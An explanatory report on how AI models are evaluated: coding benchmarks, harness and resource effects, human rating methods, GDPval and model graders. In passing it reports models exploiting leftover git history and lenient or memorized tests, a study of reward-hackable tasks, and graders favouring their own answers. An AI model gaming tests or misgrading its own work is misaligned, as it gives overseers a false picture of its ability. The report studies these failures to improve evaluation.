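Lenient tests account for some of these passes. The agents' review put 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks in this category, while the engineers had it as their most common complaint for 9.4%. But even if the model passed all of those tasks, 3.6 points remain by the agents' count and 5 by the engineers'. Those passes came from tasks with other faults, such as overly strict tests or misleading instructions, so the model must have guessed or remembered what the tests required. OpenAI's February audit had found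 some signs of memorization in SWE-Bench Pro, though they were rarer and no model had reproduced a complete fix.

The rise from 23.3% to 80.3% also overstates how much the models improved. GPT-5, the original model, now scores 41.8% on Scale's leaderboard at its high reasoning setting. Some of the leaderboard's results come from runs limited to 50 turns and others from runs of up to 250. The original model could therefore have achieved roughly a third of the 57-point rise with a more generous setup.

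A revised version, SWE-bench Pro V2, has 642 tasks. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) reports that 23 of the 100 tasks checked had tests that a wrong fix could pass.

### Would a maintainer accept the code?

The maintainers of a software project, who decide which changes go in, care whether code is readable and follows the project's conventions as well as whether it passes the tests. METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches written by five AI models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. The patches covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

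The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had accepted years before. They accepted only 68% of these, so maintainers evidently disagree with each other or change their standards over time. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68% to get an adjusted score. A model with 34% of its patches accepted, for example, would score 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the models' scores were on average 24 points lower than under the automated tests. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been accepted into the projects. METR's error margins leave out the uncertainty in the 68% figure, which is based on only 47 patches, but the gap is large and appeared in all three projects.

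The maintainers rejected some patches for poor style and others because they broke unrelated code. Some patches did not fix the problem at all, which fits the evidence that many of the tests are too lenient. The reasons for rejection also showed differences between models that did not appear in the test scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, and GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than Anthropic's models.

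METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human developer normally gets comments and tries again, and better prompting might have fixed many of the complaints. METR also found that the maintainers' verdicts improved 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but it calls this evidence weak. The difference was no longer statistically significant when METR counted only the models that were the best when released.

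### What labs report in late 2026

No single benchmark has replaced SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic still reported both Verified and Pro in June 2026. OpenAI's September announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, highlights Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests whether an agent can complete technical jobs by typing commands. InfoQ (2026) lists scores of 57.9% on that benchmark and 74.1% on another, DeepSWE v1.1.

Some newer tests are designed to measure what METR's maintainers cared about. FrontierCode, from the AI coding company Cognition, consists of difficult tasks that require code meeting the standards of a high-quality production codebase. Claude Fable 5, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, scored about 80% on SWE-Bench Pro but only 29.3% on FrontierCode, according to The Decoder. The two benchmarks also use different tasks, so the gap can't be attributed to code quality alone. By November,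 OpenAI was reporting GPT-6.2's results on a second version of FrontierCode (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*).

Completed projects also get more attention. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) opens with work the models did during testing, including software migrations that Anthropic's engineers would otherwise have found infeasible. Such projects are closer to real use than any benchmark, but nobody can rerun them on a competitor's model to compare scores.

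The new benchmarks can be small. DeepSWE has 113 tasks, according to a review of the launch by Vellum, a company that sells tools for building AI applications. GPT-6 Astra scored 74.1% on it, compared with 72.7% for its predecessor, a difference of less than two tasks.

### Building the harness

Even a benchmark with perfect tests would give different scores under different harnesses. Anthropic found that Claude had gained an unfair advantage on some internal tasks by reading the git history (a record of changes to the code) left over from earlier trials. Starting each trial in a clean environment prevents this. It also stops one full disk or crashed database from causing a series of failures that look like separate evidence against the model.

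Epoch AI makes many such decisions when it runs *SWE-bench Verified*. It cuts off the network and deletes all git history from after the issue, because that history contains the human fix. It tells the model how many tokens (pieces of text) it may use and warns it not to change the tests. It leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they do not run reliably on its machines. OpenAI left out 23 when it tested GPT-5, and Anthropic left out 11 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Leaving out 16 tasks could move a score by at most 3.2 points, and probably moves it far less. Other choices have larger effects. The same models scored significantly higher after Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits in February 2026.

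Anthropic recommends grading what an agent produced rather than checking that it took particular steps in a particular order, as designers are often tempted to do, because agents regularly find valid routes that nobody expected. It also suggests partial credit, so that a customer service agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund scores higher than one that fails immediately.

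People still have to read transcripts, because a grader that checks only the result cannot detect whether the agent solved the problem or copied an old answer. Anthropic does not take a score at face value until someone has read the transcripts. Reading them also reveals unfair failures. In some of METR's tasks, the instructions told the agent to reach a certain score, but the grader required it to exceed that score, so models that stopped at the stated score failed and did worse than models that ignored it.

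CORE-Bench, which asks an agent to reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data, shows how much these faults can affect a score. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42%. After Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, tried a different scaffold and looked into the failures, the score eventually rose to 95%. The benchmark's developers explain the increase in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. Replacing their standard scaffold with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, raised the score to 78%. Correcting the grades on eight tasks and removing one impossible task accounted for the rest of the increase.

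Some of the grading errors came from the way the developers allowed for variation between runs. They had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within the range predicted from the results. When all three runs gave exactly the same number, the range shrank to that single number, and the grader rejected answers that differed only by rounding. In an example from Anthropic, 96.12 was marked wrong because the expected answer was 96.124991…. Few people noticed these errors while the best agents scored about 20%, because most failures were the agents' own mistakes.

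The change of scaffold also reversed a ranking. With the standard scaffold, the older Opus 4.1 scored 51%, nine points more than Opus 4.5. Switching to Claude Code lowered Opus 4.1's score by almost ten points and raised Opus 4.5's by 36. The developers had assumed that using one scaffold for all models would allow a fair comparison. They suspect that the newer models are tuned to work with Claude Code. If so, a shared scaffold favours some models, but using a different scaffold for each makes it unclear how much of the score is due to the model.

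### Computing resources

An agent that installs software and runs programs needs memory and processing time, and the amount it gets can also change its score. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026), Anthropic reports running the same Claude model on the same Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks with six levels of resources. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher at the most generous level than at the strictest, which is more than the gap between many neighbouring models on a leaderboard.

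The increase had two causes. Under the strictest setting, the system shut down any trial that exceeded the recommended memory, even briefly, and 5.8% of trials failed because of infrastructure errors. Allowing three times the recommended resources cut this to 2.1%, but the success rate hardly changed because most of the trials that had crashed were going to fail anyway. When the limit was raised further, errors fell by only another 1.6 percentage points while success rose by almost 4, because the extra memory let the agent solve tasks that it could not solve before.

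In one statistics task, some models begin by installing many data analysis packages. If memory is low, the installation crashes before they write any code. Other models write the mathematics from scratch, which needs much less memory. The memory limit can therefore affect which model scores higher. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points.

Anthropic recommends treating leaderboard gaps of less than 3 points with suspicion unless the setups are known to match. Scores also vary by chance. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus found in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that SWE-bench Verified scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which single run they picked.

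Terminal-Bench's maintainers used Anthropic's method for version 4.0, released in August 2026. They ran the tasks with plenty of resources to find limits that would not affect the scores, and set an eight-hour limit for every task. They also fixed 19 tasks and removed eight, including two that all the latest models solved every time and two whose solutions had become public. Under the new version numbering, a lab must rerun its trials when the first digit changes, need only regrade them when the second changes, and can keep its old scores when the third changes.

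## How human evaluation is run

Software can check whether a program runs, but labs need people to judge whether a letter to a grieving customer is tactful. Labs usually show a rater two answers to the same request and ask which is better. *Which Prompts Make The Difference?* (2023) explains that researchers often consider such relative judgements less subjective and more consistent than absolute ones. A rater who can't decide whether a letter deserves six or seven out of ten may still be sure that it is better than another.

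### Prompts and raters

Suppose Heron's builders want to know which of two versions of the model writes better. They first need prompts. Real conversations show what users want and how they ask for it, but many are trivial or near-duplicates. Prompts written for the evaluation cover the range of requests more evenly, but the people writing them may forget how vague real users are.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on an earlier generation of its models, describes one such study. Meta divided a list of abilities into subcategories and collected about 7,000 prompts, spread evenly across the subcategories. The prompts covered English, reasoning, coding, Hindi, Spanish and Portuguese. Some were conversations of up to 11 turns, in which raters judged only the last answer. Meta withheld the prompts from the modelling teams, as Google DeepMind does with its assurance evaluations.

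About 60% of Meta's prompts were hard, 30% medium and 10% easy. The mix affects the win rate. If a new version of Heron wins 60% of comparisons on hard prompts and 50% on the rest, it wins 56% on Meta's mix. Among users who ask hard questions only 10% of the time, it would win 51%.

The builders then recruit raters. Fluent speakers can judge an everyday email, but a tax memo needs an accountant. The guidelines have to cover difficult comparisons, such as a well-written answer with a small factual error against a clumsy answer with none. Otherwise each rater will decide individually, and the final score will mix different standards. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of research on human feedback, recommends clear guidelines and asking raters to give reasons with their rankings. Raters usually practise on examples before their judgements count.

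### Comparing two answers

Raters should not know which model wrote which answer, and the software should show each model's answer on the left in half of the comparisons. If raters choose the left-hand answer 55% of the time when both answers are equally good, a model whose answers always appear on the left will seem better than an equally good model.

The models also need comparable settings. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta limited answers to 1,000 tokens to make the comparison with other open models fair, but warned that the limit might disadvantage its own model.

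Both Meta studies used a seven-point scale. For Llama 3, it ran from one answer being much better, through "about the same", to the other being much better. Meta counted a win only when a rater called an answer "better" or "much better", so "slightly better" did not count. That rule can reverse a result. Suppose 100 raters compare Heron's new version with the old one:

| Verdict | Raters |
|---|---|
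| New version better or much better | 20 |
| New version slightly better | 40 |
| About the same | 5 |
| Old version slightly better | 5 |
| Old version better or much better | 30 |

Under Meta's rule, with ties excluded, the old version wins 30 of 50 comparisons, or 60%. If slight preferences count, the new version wins 60 of 95, or 63%. Both rules are valid, so the lab has to decide whether a slight improvement for most people matters more than a clear decline for a large minority.

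Several raters often judge each pair of answers. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), a multilingual evaluation with about 90,000 human judgements, three people judged each item and the majority decided. If all three gave different verdicts on a pair, the researchers recorded a tie. Majority voting helps when raters make independent mistakes. If each of three raters is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time. Majority voting doesn't correct a mistake that all three share, such as trusting whichever answer sounds more confident.

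Careful teams also check the raters. They include some pairs in which one response is clearly better, repeat others with the sides swapped, and look for raters who finish implausibly fast. Raters who often contradict their own earlier judgments add noise, even if they are well qualified.

### Measuring agreement

Two raters can agree fairly often by luck. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this. Suppose two raters judge the same 100 pairs:

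| | Second rater prefers A | Second rater prefers B |
|---|---|---|
| First rater prefers A | 50 | 10 |
| First rater prefers B | 20 | 20 |

They agree on 70 pairs. The first rater chose A 60% of the time and the second 70%. If they had chosen at random in those proportions, they would both have picked A in 42% of pairs (0.6 × 0.7) and B in 12% (0.4 × 0.3), so they would have agreed 54% of the time. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could have been:

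κ = (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) ≈ 0.35

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. When one verdict dominates, kappa can be low even though the raters usually agree. If each rater prefers A in 95 of 100 pairs, and they never both prefer B, they agree 90% of the time, but chance alone predicts 90.5%, so kappa falls slightly below zero. For this reason, *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?* (2026) uses Gwet's AC2, which is less sensitive to lopsided verdicts and gives partial credit when raters choose nearby scores on a scale. The paper's two human raters had an AC2 of 0.588 when they scored how well a set of categories was organised.

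### From votes to ratings

With only two versions of Heron to compare, the builders can report a win rate, but they also need to know how many comparisons it is based on. The standard error of a win rate, which is its typical chance variation, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the win rate and n is the number of comparisons. With 400 comparisons and a win rate near 50%, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points. A 95% range extends about two standard errors either way, so if the measured win rate is 55%, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50.1%, which is almost no preference, to 59.9%. To distinguish 52% from 50% equally well, the team would need about 2,500 comparisons. Three verdicts on the same prompt do not count as three independent comparisons, because they share whatever is unusual about that prompt.

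With twenty models, comparing every pair thoroughly becomes expensive. The Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians published in 1952, fills the gaps. It gives each model a strength, a for model A and b for model B, and predicts:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a))

Item response theory uses the same curve, with a question in place of the opponent. Software finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most likely. Only differences in strength matter, so leaderboards usually convert the strengths to the Elo scale from chess, where one unit of strength is about 174 points. A lead of 100 Elo points means a win rate of about 64%, and a lead of 200 means about 76%. The 55% result from 400 comparisons is a lead of 35 points, with a plausible range of about 1 to 70.

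If Heron leads a rival by 100 points and the rival leads a third model by 100, Bradley–Terry predicts that Heron will beat the third model 76% of the time, even if the two have never been compared directly. The prediction assumes that one number describes each model. It can fail if Heron is strong at exactly the tasks where the third model is even stronger.

The best-known ratings of this kind come from Chatbot Arena, a public website that academic researchers opened in 2023 and described in *Chatbot Arena* (2024). A visitor types a prompt, and the site selects two anonymous models and shows their answers. The visitor can continue the conversation and then votes for one answer, a tie, or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports a total of more than 3 million votes by early 2025.

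Unlike raters in a lab's study, arena voters get no training or guidelines, and they write their own prompts. They know better than a hired rater what they wanted from an answer, but they may not know whether it is true. Labs have also tested many private variants of a model in arenas before choosing one to publish, which can inflate the published variant's rating.

### GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses expert comparisons to evaluate models on professional work. It covers 44 mostly digital occupations, including lawyers, nurses and film editors, from nine large sectors of the US economy. Contributors needed at least four years' experience and had 14 on average. They went through an interview, a background check, training and a quiz, and fewer than 10% of applicants contributed tasks to the full set.

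Each expert turned work from their own career into a task with a request, usually some reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet or slide deck. The average task takes a professional about seven hours. OpenAI's models flagged possible omissions, and then at least three people reviewed each task. One reviewer came from the same occupation and checked that a colleague could do the job with the information provided. OpenAI published 220 of the 1,320 tasks in the full set.

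For the 220 public tasks, other professionals from each task's occupation received the request, the files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work. They ranked the work and explained their choices in writing. Each model attempted each task three times and three people graded each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. A comparison took more than an hour on average, so testing one model took about as many hours as one person works in a year, which is hardly practical for every checkpoint.

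The blinding was imperfect. OpenAI removed model names from the files, but its own models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. Rewriting everything in a neutral style would have hidden these clues but also changed the work the experts were judging.

The experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, with half credit when one called a tie and the other chose a winner. If there were no ties and each side won half the comparisons, 71% would correspond to a kappa of about 0.42. This agreement is well above chance, but low enough that one expert's verdict is weak evidence about a single piece of work.

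Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the first round, matched or beat the professional's work in 47.6% of comparisons. Patwardhan and colleagues first described this result as "just over half" and corrected it to just under half in a revision of the paper. Experts particularly liked Claude's formatting and slide layouts, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions.

When OpenAI had other experts review the tasks GPT-5 had lost, they most often judged its work usable but weaker than the human's. In about 29% of ratings, they judged the work bad or worse, including roughly 3% in which they judged it catastrophic, for example because it gave a wrong diagnosis. In another 23%, they preferred the model's work after all. A win rate doesn't show this range, because a slightly plain report and a dangerous diagnosis each count as one loss.

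GDPval's prompts also specify each task in detail, whereas employees often have to work out missing context themselves. In one experiment, OpenAI cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find a figure in the files. GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out the missing context.

By April 2026 the scores were much higher. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* lists these rates of wins or ties:

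| Model | GDPval wins or ties |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |

Ties count in full, so a model that only matched the professional every time would score 100%. The gap between OpenAI's two models equals about four tasks out of 220.

Later figures compare models with each other instead. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports results on GDPval-AA v2. The testing company Artificial Analysis adapted this version from OpenAI's tasks and scores models on it in Elo points. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1,748 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,494, which implies that Sol would win about 81% of comparisons with GPT-5.5. Claude Fable 5 scored highest at 1,760, but its 12-point lead implies that it would win only 52% of comparisons with Sol.

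OpenAI's launch tables for GPT-6 Astra in September included no GDPval score. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested the model and found it about 45 points below its predecessor, Sol. At that gap, Astra would be expected to win about 44% of comparisons with Sol, although it beat Sol on many other benchmarks. Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for Sol, and may have stopped before its work was as thorough.

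To check whether GDPval results relate to what customers do, OpenAI's economists compared 19 kinds of business department in *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026). They found that use of frontier models tended to grow faster where GPT-5.6 had improved more on GDPval. The correlation was 0.34, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). Improvement on GDPval therefore statistically accounts for about 12% of the variation in growth between departments. With only 19 departments, a correlation of that size could also arise by chance.

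### What sways raters

Meta found that tone, structure and verbosity heavily influenced raters' verdicts in its Llama 3 evaluations, and said it was optimising for these factors in post-training. That makes sense if users care about them too. But a lab that trains on its raters' preferences and then tests with similar raters cannot easily tell whether the model has become more useful or only more pleasing.

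Formatting mattered in GDPval as well. Black squares had appeared in more than half of GPT-5's PDFs. OpenAI wrote a general prompt that told the model to convert its documents to images, look at them and fix any faults. The squares disappeared, and the model's win rate rose by 5 points. The prompt also told the model to check that its work was correct and complete, which may account for some of the gain. It is reasonable to mark down a report full of black squares, since a client would do the same, but a lab could mistake the 5 points for better professional judgement when much of the improvement was in layout.

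A confident tone is a clearer case of bias, because it can hide mistakes. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) tested this by generating answers that varied in assertiveness and complexity, then asking people to mark the errors and give an overall preference. People preferred the more assertive answers. Assertiveness also distorted how many factual errors they reported, so asking raters to count errors instead of choosing a favourite did not remove the bias. Their overall preferences gave too little weight to factual accuracy and consistency. The study also found preliminary evidence that training on such preferences makes models more assertive.

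Raters' standards also change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on models whose versions never changed. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In the 14 pairs that voters judged often in both years, that share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

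Harder questions don't seem to fully explain the rise. It remained after Chen and colleagues controlled for the prompts' language and difficulty, although they had only labels describing the prompts, not the text. It also appeared when they followed individual voters over time, using network addresses as an imperfect way to identify them. Newcomers in 2024 were harsher from their first recorded vote than newcomers in 2023. Voters had probably become harsher because they were used to better AI, on the site or elsewhere.

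Relative judgements were much more stable. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. Because raters' standards rise over time, Heron's builders can't compare a satisfaction score from last year with one from today. An unchanged model will seem to get worse, and a better one may seem not to improve. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes across the whole site barely moved, from 19.4% to 20.6%, even though the average model at the end of that period would have been expected to beat the average model at the start about 78% of the time. Chen and colleagues recommend having raters judge some old, unchanged models in every period. When they used other models' results to estimate the shift in standards and subtracted it, the average monthly rise fell from 1.40 points to 0.19.

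### Style control

Chatbot Arena introduced a correction for length and formatting, called style control, in 2024. It adds a term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a − w·d))

Here d is the difference in style between the two answers, such as how much longer A's answer is, and w is the effect of that difference on voters. The software estimates w together with the models' strengths. In practice the formula has several such terms, for length and for the numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases.

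Suppose Heron wins 60% of its comparisons with a rival, and its answers are typically 50% longer. If the software estimates from the votes that an answer that much longer wins 55% of the time between equally strong models, style control reduces Heron's win rate to about 55%. To estimate the effect of length, the software needs votes in which the difference in length varies. If Heron's answers were always longer by the same amount, the software could not separate the effect of length from Heron's strength using votes between these two models alone.

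Style control can overcorrect. A longer answer sometimes wins because it contains a step the user needed, and style control removes part of that advantage too. It also can't adjust for features that nobody has measured. A confident tone is harder to measure than length, so an assertive model can keep its advantage after the adjustment. Labs make similar adjustments outside arenas. For example, OpenAI reported a length-adjusted score for GPT-6 Astra on HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark.

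### When raters want different things

Raters disagree because their tastes differ, as well as by mistake. Suppose 60% of Heron's users like brief answers and 40% like detailed ones. The brief version would win 60% of the votes, however many the lab collected. Counting only the majority's choice on each prompt would make the minority harder to see, because the brief version would win on most prompts.

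*Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) criticises Chatbot Arena and similar benchmarks for averaging over all users, which implicitly assumes that they share the same preferences. The alternative is to rank models separately for different people, but each person supplies only a few votes, so the standard errors are larger.

Repeated judgements can help separate error from taste. If a rater sees the same pair twice and picks a different response the second time, the verdict was partly noise, and clearer guidelines or more raters may help. If two raters each stick to their choice but disagree with each other, they probably want different things. The lab then has to decide whom it is building the model for, or let users choose a style, because more data won't resolve the disagreement.

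Experts can also differ in this way. METR's software maintainers may have done so when they rejected patches that their own projects had accepted. If a lab treats all such disagreement as carelessness, it will push its raters towards a single style and report high agreement without learning which style its customers prefer.

### Work that raters can no longer judge

Human evaluation becomes harder as models improve. In GDPval, experts agreed with each other most about the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell from a professional's. When the model's work and the professional's are both good, the difference may be one wrong assumption deep in a spreadsheet. A rater from outside the field is unlikely to find it and may judge by tone and layout instead. A specialist can find it but needs time; GDPval's experts took 109 minutes on average to grade a task they had not seen before.

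Labs can pay for that time, but only on a small number of tasks. They can also give raters a rubric, which is a written list of specific points to check. A rater who can't judge a whole financial model may be able to check whether it uses the right tax rate and whether the totals match. The verdict then covers only the faults that the rubric's author thought of. Where possible, labs choose tasks that software can check, such as mathematical proofs written in Lean.

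When professionals' work is no longer a demanding comparison, evaluators can compare a model's work with a stronger model's instead. Patwardhan and colleagues anticipated this when they designed GDPval, and pointed out that evaluation by win rate therefore has no upper limit. But a judge must still be able to tell which of two excellent pieces of work is better.

Labs increasingly use another model to grade responses, and calibrate it against human verdicts. OpenAI's experimental grader for GDPval agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. The grader was less reliable on work from OpenAI's own stronger models, and the company still recommended using human experts.

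## Using models as graders

Expert comparisons like GDPval's are too slow for everyday development, so labs often have a language model grade the answers instead. A model grader, also called an LLM-as-judge, can score thousands of answers overnight, including answers to open questions that code cannot check. It also makes mistakes, some of which favour particular models.

### Three forms of grading

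Suppose Heron's builders ask it when Norway left its union with Sweden, and it replies, "That happened in 1905." They can give the grader a *reference answer*, "1905", and ask whether the reply matches. The grader can do this without any knowledge of history, and it can accept wording that an exact text match would reject. But an error in the reference can make the grade wrong.

A letter to a grieving customer has no reference answer, so the builders write a *rubric*, with criteria such as "apologises for the delay". The grader decides whether the letter meets each criterion, or gives it a mark on a scale. Long scales can suggest more precision than the grader has. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) reports that GPT-4 gave marks out of ten on an earlier benchmark, ELITR-Bench, but comparing them with human scores showed that it could distinguish only three levels. These were roughly 1–2, 3–5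 and 6–10, so a 7 meant about the same as a 9.

The builders can also show the grader two letters and ask which is better. They can turn the results of this *pairwise comparison* into win rates and Elo ratings, as they can with human votes. The method requires no absolute standard, so the builders can't learn from it whether both letters are bad.

### HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) uses rubrics on a large scale. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for its 5,000 realistic health conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. In two examples from *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), an answer earns 7 points for saying that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one.

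GPT-4.1 checks the answer against each criterion. The score is the total points for the criteria the answer meets, divided by the maximum possible points. Suppose a rubric has three positive criteria worth 7, 5 and 3 points, and a penalty of 8 points for dangerous advice. An answer that meets the first two criteria scores 12 out of 15, or 80%. If it also contains the dangerous advice, it scores 4 out of 15, or 27%.

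The physicians make most of the medical judgments when they write the criteria, so GPT-4.1 mainly has to check whether the answer contains a particular statement, perhaps in other words.

OpenAI tested the grader by comparing its verdicts with physicians' on 60,896 examples. GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians at least as well as the average physician did in five of the seven themes, and never ranked in the bottom third, according to *Health-SCORE* (2026). Agnoli and colleagues repeated the check on 3,000 examples using macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives "met" and "not met" verdicts equal weight. GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 for agreement with the physicians, who scored 0.681 for agreement with each other. A newer open model, Gemma-4-31B, did about as well, scoring 0.698 compared with the physicians' 0.672, according to *MeditronFO* (2026).

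These results show that the grader is about as good as a second physician, which is a fairly low bar because physicians often disagreed with each other. They don't show whether the criteria are the right ones. *GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench for weighting its criteria without a transparent rationale or a formal link to medical evidence.

### Agreement with people

MT-Bench, published by Zheng and colleagues in 2023, was the first large study of model graders. Experts and GPT-4 each compared two models' answers to the same prompt. GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as two people agreed with each other. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) points out that the study also found graders were biased by the order of the answers, their length and whether the grader had written them.

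Model graders look less reliable in a recent test. For *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), people compared 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages, choosing a winner or a tie for relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. The best of twelve graders from 2025 or earlier, Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched the human verdict 68.8% of the time. A rule that always gave the most common human verdict for each kind of comparison would have matched it 66.0% of the time.

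Ties caused much of the problem. In the safety comparisons, for example, people called a tie 95% of the time, whereas model graders tended to pick a winner. Only one person labelled each pair, so nobody knows how often two people would have agreed. The agreement figure isn't directly comparable with MT-Bench's, and it doesn't show that graders have got worse.

Asking a grader to explain its verdict doesn't make the verdict trustworthy. Mikhailov and colleagues showed people only the graders' explanations and asked which answer each one favoured. When the grader had been wrong, its explanation argued for the wrong verdict so coherently that readers inferred that verdict 87% of the time and the correct one only 2%.

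In this test, a majority vote among the five best graders did slightly worse than Gemini alone. Voting can't remove a mistake that most of the voters share, whether they are people or models, and these five models agreed with each other more (kappa 0.46) than with people (0.28).

### Answer order and length

To measure the effect of answer order, Mikhailov and colleagues had each grader compare every pair twice, swapping the answers between runs. On average, graders chose the answer in first position both times in 15.0% of decisions, and the one in second position both times in 4.2%. The effect was much smaller in the best graders. Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured the first position both times in 2.2% of decisions and the second in 1.1%, while GPT-5 slightly favoured the second. But even Gemini changed its verdict in some way after 13% of the swaps. The usual remedy is to run both orders and record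 a tie if the grader picks different winners.

Length is harder to deal with because a longer answer may be better. In the same data, graders chose the longer answer 64.9% of the time and people chose it 60.2% of the time. For overall quality, graders and people hardly differed when the answers were similar in length, but when one answer was at least twice as long as the other, graders were 9.1 percentage points more likely than people to choose it.

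In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) found that newer models ranked longer answers much higher. Eight models each answered 620 questions from practising physicians, then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model wrote them. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places. The physicians had not finished their own review, so some of the longer answers may have deserved their higher rank. But the paper also describes an earlier experiment in which long answers kept their high scores even when researchers paired them with unrelated questions.

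Specific criteria may reduce graders' bias toward longer answers, since padding doesn't help an answer meet a criterion like "tells the user to call an ambulance". On HealthBench, *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) found almost no correlation between length and score (0.08 at most). However, the answers came from small models whose average lengths were similar, so this was not a demanding test.

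### Preference for the grader's own answers

A grader that ranks its own answer first may be biased, or its answer may be the best. To distinguish the two, Ansari and colleagues compared the rank each of eight models gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. All eight ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest gap, at 2.94 places. It gave its own answers an average rank of about 1.7, while the others gave them about 4.7.

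Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers only 0.97 places higher than the other models did, but the gap could hardly have been larger. The other models already ranked those answers about second on average, and Opus 5 ranked them first almost every time.

Hiding the models' names made little difference to the bias. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the names, the bias fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15 on the same questions. The graders were probably responding to familiar style or reasoning. Removing the rubric didn't reduce the bias either.

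The evidence is firmer for tasks with known correct answers. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked models whether programs passed unit tests, then compared the verdicts with the real results. GPT-5 was right 97% of the time. But when a program had failed a test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to say it had passed if GPT-5 had written the program as if an unrelated model had. Some of this difference arose because strong models' mistakes are harder to spot. When Pombal and colleagues compared programs of similar grading difficulty, the ratio was still between 7 and 15 in the three groups where they could calculate it. A model that misunderstands a problem when writing a program may well misunderstand it again when grading the program.

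On HealthBench, the same researchers compared each grader's scores with a majority vote of five models, adjusting for the grader's general leniency. GPT-5 gave itself between 4 and 5 extra points out of 100, a small Gemma model gave itself nearly 11, and Llama 4 Maverick gave itself none. The bias affected criteria that subtract points and criteria about communication more than others.

The bias can also be small or reversed. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that Gemma and Llama graders favoured their own families by 3.8% and 2.6%, while a Qwen grader was 2.8% harsher on its own family. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured its own programming answers but not its medical ones. A lab therefore has to measure the bias for its own grader and tasks.

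Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was considerably worse in pairwise comparison than with rubrics or scores. This is a problem for a lab that uses its current model to compare its next one with a competitor's. A panel of graders from different companies reduced the bias without eliminating it.

### Correcting for an imperfect grader

Most evaluation systems treat a grader's verdicts as the truth or apply rough corrections, according to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026). A lab can do better with a pass/fail grader if it knows the grader's *sensitivity*, the share of good answers it passes, and *specificity*, the share of bad answers it fails.

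Suppose the sensitivity is 0.9 and the specificity is 0.8, and 60 of Heron's 100 answers are good. The grader passes 54 of the good answers and wrongly passes 8 of the 40 bad ones, so it reports a pass rate of 62%. In general:

judged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Rearranging this gives the correction:

true rate = (judged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

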